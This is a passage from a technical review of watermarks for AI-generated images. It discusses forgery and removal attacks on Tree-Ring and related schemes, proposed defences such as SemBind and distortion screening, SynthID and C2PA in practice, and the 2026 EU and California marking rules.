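The low rates on FLUX.1 are also weak evidence of security. When Müller and colleagues simply redrew marked pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detector found the mark in 95% of those from SD2.1-Anime and all of those from SDXL, but in only 13% of those from FLUX.1. The Tree-Ring mark in FLUX.1 seems hard to copy using Stable Diffusion 2.1 largely because it usually doesn't survive being redrawn, which also makes it easy to remove.

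A version of the attack designed to remove the mark confirms this. It again needs one marked picture and the proxy, and it cut detection to 3% on SD2.1-Anime, 12% on SDXL, 14% on PixArt-Σ and 0% on FLUX.1. Lin and Juarez's most effective removal attack, by contrast, required the provider's autoencoder.

Both versions that alter an existing image damage it. Müller and colleagues measured the change with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look (0 means identical). On SDXL, 43% of forgeries passed at an average LPIPS of 0.12, and 99% passed at 0.24. Small faces and lettering were damaged most, although an attacker can exclude them from the changes. Averaging 5,000 pictures gave an LPIPS of only 0.04.

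### Why the key transfers between models

To find out why a different model can recover the key, Müller and colleagues tried many pairs of generators and proxies. Close relatives of Stable Diffusion worked almost perfectly as proxies for one another. The attack also transferred well to models with a similar design that other teams had trained from scratch on different pictures. It tended to work better when the two models' autoencoders behaved more similarly. This makes sense because inversion starts from the latent, and autoencoders that compress a picture in similar ways produce similar latents.

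But this is only a correlation, and forgery doesn't seem to require similar autoencoders. Lee and colleagues forged Stable Diffusion 2.1's Tree-Ring mark using Stable Diffusion 3 as the proxy, although its latent has 16 channels instead of 4. The detector accepted 97% of the forgeries at a threshold of 0.1% false positives. They attribute this to the larger latent, which can capture finer detail. If they are right, newer public models could be better proxies for older generators, and a provider cannot rely on an unusual autoencoder to prevent forgery.

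### The 2026 reproduction

In September 2026, Tamim and colleagues published a student course project that independently tested the attack for generating new pictures. They used SDXL as the generator and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. The detector accepted all six genuine pictures, none of six unmarked ones and five of six forgeries. Each forgery took about five and a half minutes on free online hardware.

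The sample is very small, so the 95% confidence interval for the forgery rate is wide, from 44% to 97%, and includes the original result. All the pictures also shared one key, and nobody edited them before detection. A second run eleven days later gave identical scores, but it repeated the same trials, so it shows that the code is reliable and adds no new evidence about the rate.

The detector's scores show that a forged mark is usually a degraded copy, which is not visible in its yes-or-no decisions. The average $\eta$, which is lower when the match to the key is closer, was 1,097 for genuine pictures, 1,391 for forgeries and 1,624 for unmarked pictures. The one rejected forgery scored 1,558, well inside the range of the unmarked ones.

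### Why a stricter threshold fails

Requiring a closer match would have rejected at least half of the forgeries in the reproduction while still accepting a typical genuine picture. The median p-value was about $10^{-37}$ for genuine pictures and $2\times10^{-5}$ for forgeries.

A stricter detection threshold can't separate forgeries from genuine pictures once people edit their pictures. The detector has to tolerate the errors that editing introduces, so it also tolerates a forger's errors. Müller and colleagues compared forgeries with genuine pictures after ordinary changes such as JPEG compression, added noise, a slight rotation or a small crop. The scores overlapped on both generators they examined, SD2.1-Anime and PixArt-Σ, so any threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject genuine pictures that someone had compressed or cropped.

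A strict threshold may not help, even with unedited pictures, if the proxy resembles the generator closely enough. In *SemBind*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the Tree-Ring detector to a theoretical false positive rate of one in a million. The detector still accepted at least 99% of the new pictures they forged against Stable Diffusion 2.1, whether the proxy was the same model or the older version 1.5.

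### Changing the noise for every picture

Gaussian Shading, another semantic watermark from 2024, has no fixed pattern that averaging images could reveal. The provider starts with a message, such as a customer's number, repeats it many times and encrypts it with a fresh random value for each picture. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one number in the starting noise. Since encrypted bits look random, the noise still follows a Gaussian distribution. To read the message, the detector inverts the picture, decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote over the repeated copies.

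Yang and colleagues reported that averaging also defeats Gaussian Shading. According to Müller and colleagues, this was because the implementation Yang's group used had the same key and random value for every picture. With fresh values, averaging 5,000 pictures produced no accepted forgeries on any of the four generators. However, the provider then has to keep track of the values it needs for decryption.

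Fresh noise does not stop an attacker who copies it from a single picture. With a threshold of one false positive in a million, the detector accepted between 93% and 99.5% of newly generated forgeries on the first three generators and 66% on FLUX.1. These rates are mostly higher than Tree-Ring's despite the much stricter threshold, because Gaussian Shading embeds a stronger signal. The consequences are also worse, because a forgery can incriminate a particular person. In every accepted case, the detector searched a pool of 100,000 customers and picked the one whose picture the attacker had copied.

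Stronger cryptography does not prevent forgery either. The PRC watermark hides a pseudorandom code in the starting noise, so nobody without the key can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones. Lin and Juarez wanted this kind of guarantee against removal. But an attacker can copy a pattern without recognising it, and Zhang and colleagues' forgeries of PRC passed 93% to 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues found PRC harder to forge when the proxy differed from the generator, so the high rates may depend on using closely related models.

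### Tying the mark to the content

SemBind, from a group that includes several of Gaussian Shading's inventors, makes the mark depend on what the picture shows. The provider trains a private network that turns a picture into a string of bits. Pictures from the same prompt should get nearly the same string, and pictures from different prompts should get strings that disagree in about half of their bits. A secret key spreads the string over the whole starting noise as a mask $S$ of plus and minus ones. The provider multiplies the marked noise $z$ by this mask, number by number:

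$$z_{\text{bound}} = S \odot z.$$

The detector computes a mask $\hat S$ from the image being tested and multiplies the recovered noise by it. If the content matches, $\hat S$ is nearly equal to $S$, so the signs cancel and the original mark reappears. If the content is unrelated, about half of the signs are wrong and the mark can't be distinguished from noise. The scheme can be added to Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading or similar methods.

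Zhang and colleagues tested the SemBind defence on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 100 marked pictures in each setting. SemBind reduced the share of Tree-Ring forgeries on existing photographs that passed from nearly all to between 1% and 8%. The defence was much weaker against newly generated forgeries. Of these, 14% to 18% still passed when the marked pictures came from everyday captions, and 48% to 54% when they came from elaborate art prompts. The rate may be higher for art prompts because the attacker's own prompts also described artworks, which would make the bit strings more alike.

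SemBind is meant to give similar strings to pictures with similar content, so it should offer little protection against a forger who starts from a marked picture of a similar subject. Zhang and colleagues report that attackers could not easily imitate the private network or fool it by altering pixels, but this forger would not need to do either.

SemBind barely affected image quality, and Tree-Ring's average detection rate after editing fell by less than one percentage point. However, the edits were mild and did not include rotation or cropping, which Tree-Ring withstands least well. The provider must also generate an extra, unmarked picture for every request, because it has to choose the mask before generating the marked one. Detection requires the private network, the secret key and the generator, so outsiders still cannot check a picture themselves.

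Tamim and colleagues also mention MetaSeal, which uses a cryptographic signature that depends on the image's content. They partly attribute Tree-Ring's weakness to its use of one secret for both writing and checking the mark, and see schemes that separate these functions as a way to address it.

### Screening for distortion

Lee and colleagues leave the mark unchanged and look for traces of the forger's proxy. They treat the forger's estimate of the starting noise as a lossy copy and apply rate-distortion theory, which relates the information in a copy to its smallest possible error. Let $R$ be the amount of information the forger obtains, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and $D_{\text{irr}}$ the mismatch between the two models' estimates of the noise behind a picture. Their lower bound on the error is

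$$D_{\min}(R) \;\ge\; D_{\text{irr}} + \sigma^2\, 2^{-2(R-I_{\text{pen}})}, \qquad I_{\text{pen}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{D_{\text{irr}}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

More information shrinks the second term but not the first, so a forger with the wrong model can never make a perfect copy, however much computing power they have.

The formula adds $D_{\text{irr}}$, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, to $D_{\min}$, which is a mean squared error. This makes sense only under assumptions like the paper's, in which the noise is Gaussian and the two measures are closely related. Lee and colleagues call the framework an abstraction. The bound also doesn't mean that forgeries fail, because the watermark detector tolerates a good deal of distortion.

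Their measurements support the basic idea. For Tree-Ring pictures from SDXL, the mean squared error between the original and the recovered noise was 0.41 for genuine pictures and 1.22 for forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the attacker's proxy. (Two unrelated arrays of standard Gaussian noise would differ by 2 on average.) The error still rose from 0.25 to 0.62 when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was both generator and proxy. There should be no mismatch between the models in that case, so some of the distortion must come from the additional generation and inversion.

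The screening test compares the recovered noise with the original marked noise before the provider looks for the watermark. One version measures the angle between the two arrays, and another compares how neighbouring values vary together in small patches. For new Tree-Ring forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the angle separated forged from genuine pictures with an AUC of 1.000 when the provider used SDXL, PixArt-Σ, FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3. The AUC fell when the attacker and provider used the same model, to 0.955 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.943 for Stable Diffusion 3. Anyone can download the models in these tests, and a provider may well build its service on one of them, although Lee and colleagues consider an attacker with the same model unrealistic.

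The larger obstacle is that the provider must know the original starting noise. Tree-Ring's key fixes only a small part of that noise, so the provider cannot reconstruct the whole from the key. The provider would have to store the noise, or the random seed that produced it, and then find the right record for the picture under test. Lee and colleagues themselves consider such record-keeping infeasible at scale.

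Random noise and some other heavy distortions made the similarity scores of genuine pictures more variable, and Lee and colleagues accept that a badly degraded genuine picture can look like a forgery. The near-perfect AUCs don't show how many genuine pictures a provider would reject at a threshold strict enough to stop almost all forgeries.

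## Image provenance systems in use in 2026

No provider appears to have said publicly that it uses Tree-Ring. The large image generators rely mainly on watermarks added after the image is generated, such as Google's SynthID, and on signed metadata in the C2PA format. Some use both. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, for example, describes combining C2PA, SynthID and a public verification tool.

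### SynthID

SynthID marks a picture after the generator has finished it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks, an encoder that makes faint changes to the picture and a decoder that looks for them later. Write $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the decoder and $\tau$ for a random edit, such as a crop or JPEG compression. Training looks for the pair of networks that minimises

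$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\bigl[\ell\bigl(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\bigr)+\ell\bigl(g(\tau(x)),-1\bigr)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. The first term penalises the decoder for failing to detect the mark in an edited picture, and the second for detecting a mark in an edited picture that never had one. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked picture below a limit $\epsilon$. SynthID therefore learns from examples of the edits its mark has to survive. Tree-Ring needs no training, and its robustness depends on the shape of the key and on how the generator behaves.

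The decoder can also read a hidden message, called the payload, which lets one detector distinguish many generators and customers. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, stores 136 bits in a 512-pixel picture, while RingID's 2,048 keys amount to 11 bits.

Google considered marking pictures during generation, and Gowal and colleagues cite Tree-Ring as one such method. Their main objection is that such a mark depends on the generator's architecture and version, so each new model could need its own detector, whereas Google wanted one scheme for all its present and future models. They also object to the computation that inversion requires, because Google expects to run the detector several orders of magnitude more often than the encoder as platforms and search engines begin to check most of what people share. Google chose SynthID instead, accepting that it alters every picture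 slightly and makes generation a little slower.

To decide whether a score is high enough, Gowal and colleagues avoid the kind of theoretical distribution that Tree-Ring's p-value relies on. They compare the decoder's score $s$ with the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ pictures known to be unmarked:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

This works for any distribution, as long as the stored pictures resemble the ones people will check. With $n$ unmarked pictures stored, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so an owner who wants a false positive rate of one in a million needs about a million of them.

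Google tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit. With each edit at its most severe setting and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.72% of the marks. The next best method, Meta's WAM, found 83.4%. StegaStamp, which had done best in *WAVES*, found about 67%, partly because it detected only about 15% of marks after spatial edits such as cropping and rotation. Tree-Ring could not be included because the test involved adding marks to existing photographs.

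These are Google's own results for the partner version, and they cover ordinary edits. The paper describes defences against deliberate removal and forgery but gives no success rates for them. One defence is to train the encoder to fit each mark to its picture, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. The paper also suggests keeping a compact description of every generated picture and accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored description.

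### The public detector

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, after limiting it to selected testers for more than a year. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the tool detects marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Earlier public tools each recognised only one company's marks, Google's in Gemini and OpenAI's on its own website. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

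By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026). Rijo reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) that people make about a million verification requests a day across Google's tools. The detector's website limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks, so a journalist can use it to check a suspicious photograph, but a platform cannot use it to screen uploads. Google launched a separate detection service for software developers in May, according to the news site Indicator.

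### C2PA: signed metadata

C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record to the image file. The record can include the program that made the picture, when it was made, and how it was later edited. The software that writes the record adds a hash, a short code computed from the picture's data that changes if the data change, and then signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

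A valid C2PA signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the record or the picture since. It doesn't show that the record is true, so the reader still has to trust the signer. A record moved to another picture fails the check because the hash no longer matches. Unlike Tree-Ring, C2PA uses different keys for signing a record and checking it.

But the record is easy to lose. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without it, many platforms discard metadata when people upload pictures, and anyone can delete it. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, C2PA makes tampering evident but does not prevent people from removing the metadata.

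When an image's signed provenance record is missing, a checker can look up a stored copy if the image has a watermark that carries an identifier, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling* explains. The watermark only has to survive well enough for the checker to read the identifier, because the signed record supplies the details.

### How Tree-Ring compares in practice

Only C2PA lets outsiders check a picture independently, because the check requires no secret information. With Tree-Ring and SynthID, outsiders depend on a service run by the watermark's owner. Google could publish its decoder, but Gowal and colleagues warn that the watermark is particularly easy to remove when attackers have the model. A Tree-Ring owner could open a website like Google's, so public access differs partly because of what Google has chosen to build.

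Checking a Tree-Ring watermark takes more computation than checking a C2PA record or a SynthID watermark, and this is hard to change. Verifying a C2PA record takes a hash and a signature check, and SynthID needs a purpose-built decoder. Tree-Ring has to run the generator's own network once for every step of inversion. At fifty steps per image, a million checks a day would require 50 million runs of that network. A company with several incompatible generators would have to repeat the inversion with each one, unless it already knew which one to test.

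SynthID and C2PA work with any generator, because they act on the finished picture. Tree-Ring needs a generator that starts from an array of noise and whose steps the owner can retrace. Many current models meet these conditions badly or not at all:

- Flow-matching models, which include rectified-flow models such as FLUX.1-dev, do start from noise, but the mark is fragile in FLUX.1-dev, as Umrajkar and Singh found.
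- Few-step models produce a picture in a handful of large steps, so neighbouring steps are less likely to be similar enough for inversion. Some few-step samplers also add fresh noise along the way, which inversion cannot retrace.
- Autoregressive models build a picture piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the ones before it. They have no starting noise in which to put the rings, so a provider would need a different kind of mark.

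A negative result from any of these systems proves little. If the Tree-Ring detector finds no watermark, the picture may be a photograph, come from another generator, or have lost its watermark. According to its website, SynthID is not a general AI detector, and a picture without a detectable mark may still be AI-generated. A missing C2PA record is even weaker evidence, because ordinary sharing removes many of these records.

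### False alarms in a million images

Lin and Juarez warned that a positive result can also mislead if marked images are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 10,000, or 1%, carry the mark. Wen and colleagues measured a 69.4% detection rate for Tree-Ring at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, the detector would flag 6,940 marked images and 9,900 of the 990,000 unmarked ones, so only about 41% of the flagged images would carry the mark.

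The table compares this with two other cases. The second row shows the result if the owner could lower the false positive rate to one in a million without missing any more marks. The third row uses the SynthID-O result for the most severe edits.

| Case | Detection rate | False positive rate | Marked images flagged | Unmarked images flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring as tested | 69.4% | 1% | 6,940 | 9,900 | 41% |
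| Tree-Ring, hypothetical | 69.4% | 0.0001% | 6,940 | about 1 | 99.99% |
| SynthID-O | 99.72% | 0.1% | 9,972 | 990 | 91% |

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more here than raising the detection rate. Even if Tree-Ring found every marked image, a 1% false positive rate would mean that about half the images it flagged were unmarked. Gowal and colleagues therefore aim for a rate far below 1%. The SynthID-O row suggests why even 0.1% may be too high for a platform that labels pictures automatically.

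The second row overstates how many edited pictures would be detected, because a stricter threshold misses more of the damaged marks. But a typical unedited picture should easily pass a threshold of one in a million, judging by the p-values in Tamim and colleagues' reproduction. An owner could therefore use a very strict threshold to confirm that an unedited picture came from the generator, but would miss many cropped or rotated ones.

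In the first row, the detector also misses 3,060 marked images. Marked images make up about 0.3% of the images it doesn't flag, compared with 1% of all images checked. A negative result makes this particular mark less likely, but it can't show whether the image came from a generator that doesn't use the mark.

### The European Union's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The article sets no minimum detection rate and does not expressly require a free public detector.

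In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gave 2 August as the start date for the EU AI Act's transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in late July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The chairs of the European working group on marking still gave 2 August for the EU marking rules around the time California's law took effect, in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

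Independent experts drew up the code of practice, which sets out practical steps for complying with Article 50. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

Tree-Ring meets the Act's basic requirement that a machine can detect the mark. A provider would have more trouble showing that the mark is robust and reliable, because the Act takes into account what is technically feasible, and SynthID-O's results suggest that a mark can survive severe edits at a much lower false positive rate. Interoperability is also doubtful, since another company's detector would need both the key and the generator.

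### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the start of August 2026, and a new law, SB 1000, rewrote much of it on 30 September, with immediate effect. The act had applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can access in California, with a few exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

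According to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026), providers must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio file their system creates or substantially alters, to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure must give, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with widely recognised industry standards. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a separate violation.

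Providers must also offer a free, public tool that checks for their disclosures. Users must be able to upload a file or enter a web address, and to run the tool without visiting the provider's website. A provider can instead direct people to another company's tool, which could favour shared systems such as SynthID. The law forbids providers from demanding more personal information than is strictly necessary for compliance. Google's website requires users to sign in, which may raise a legal question for a provider that relies on it.

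Tree-Ring on its own would miss several of these requirements:

- **Content of the disclosure.** The key says only that a picture probably came from a certain generator. A link to a separate record for each of a million pictures would need about 20 bits, and even RingID offers 11.
- **Resistance to removal and tampering.** Müller and colleagues both removed and forged the mark with one marked picture and a public model. Ordinary cropping can also destroy it.
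- **Public checking.** A provider could build a free tool around inversion, but each check would be expensive. Another company could run the tool only if it had the generator and the key.
- **Industry standards.** C2PA allows for watermarks that point to a record, but Tree-Ring has too few keys to identify each picture.

A provider could add C2PA metadata to supply the missing information, but the metadata is easy to remove. In *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author concedes that some marking methods cannot yet withstand compression, added noise or forgery. Much will therefore depend on how strictly courts read "technically feasible". California has also prohibited people from deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*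 (2026).

### Open-weight models

None of these systems can guarantee a mark on pictures from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users run the software on their own computers and can change it. They can turn off Tree-Ring by starting from ordinary random noise, and can just as easily skip a SynthID-style encoder or leave out the C2PA record. Stable Signature is built into the model's parameters, so removing it takes more work, but a user can still replace or retrain that part of the model.

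California tries to regulate these models through the websites that distribute them. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) forbids hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that do not add the required disclosures. Under SB 1000, providers who learn that an identifiable licensee has disabled marking have 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who must then restore compliance or stop using the system. But providers do not have to monitor licensees, and a person who disables the mark on a private computer is unlikely to be noticed.
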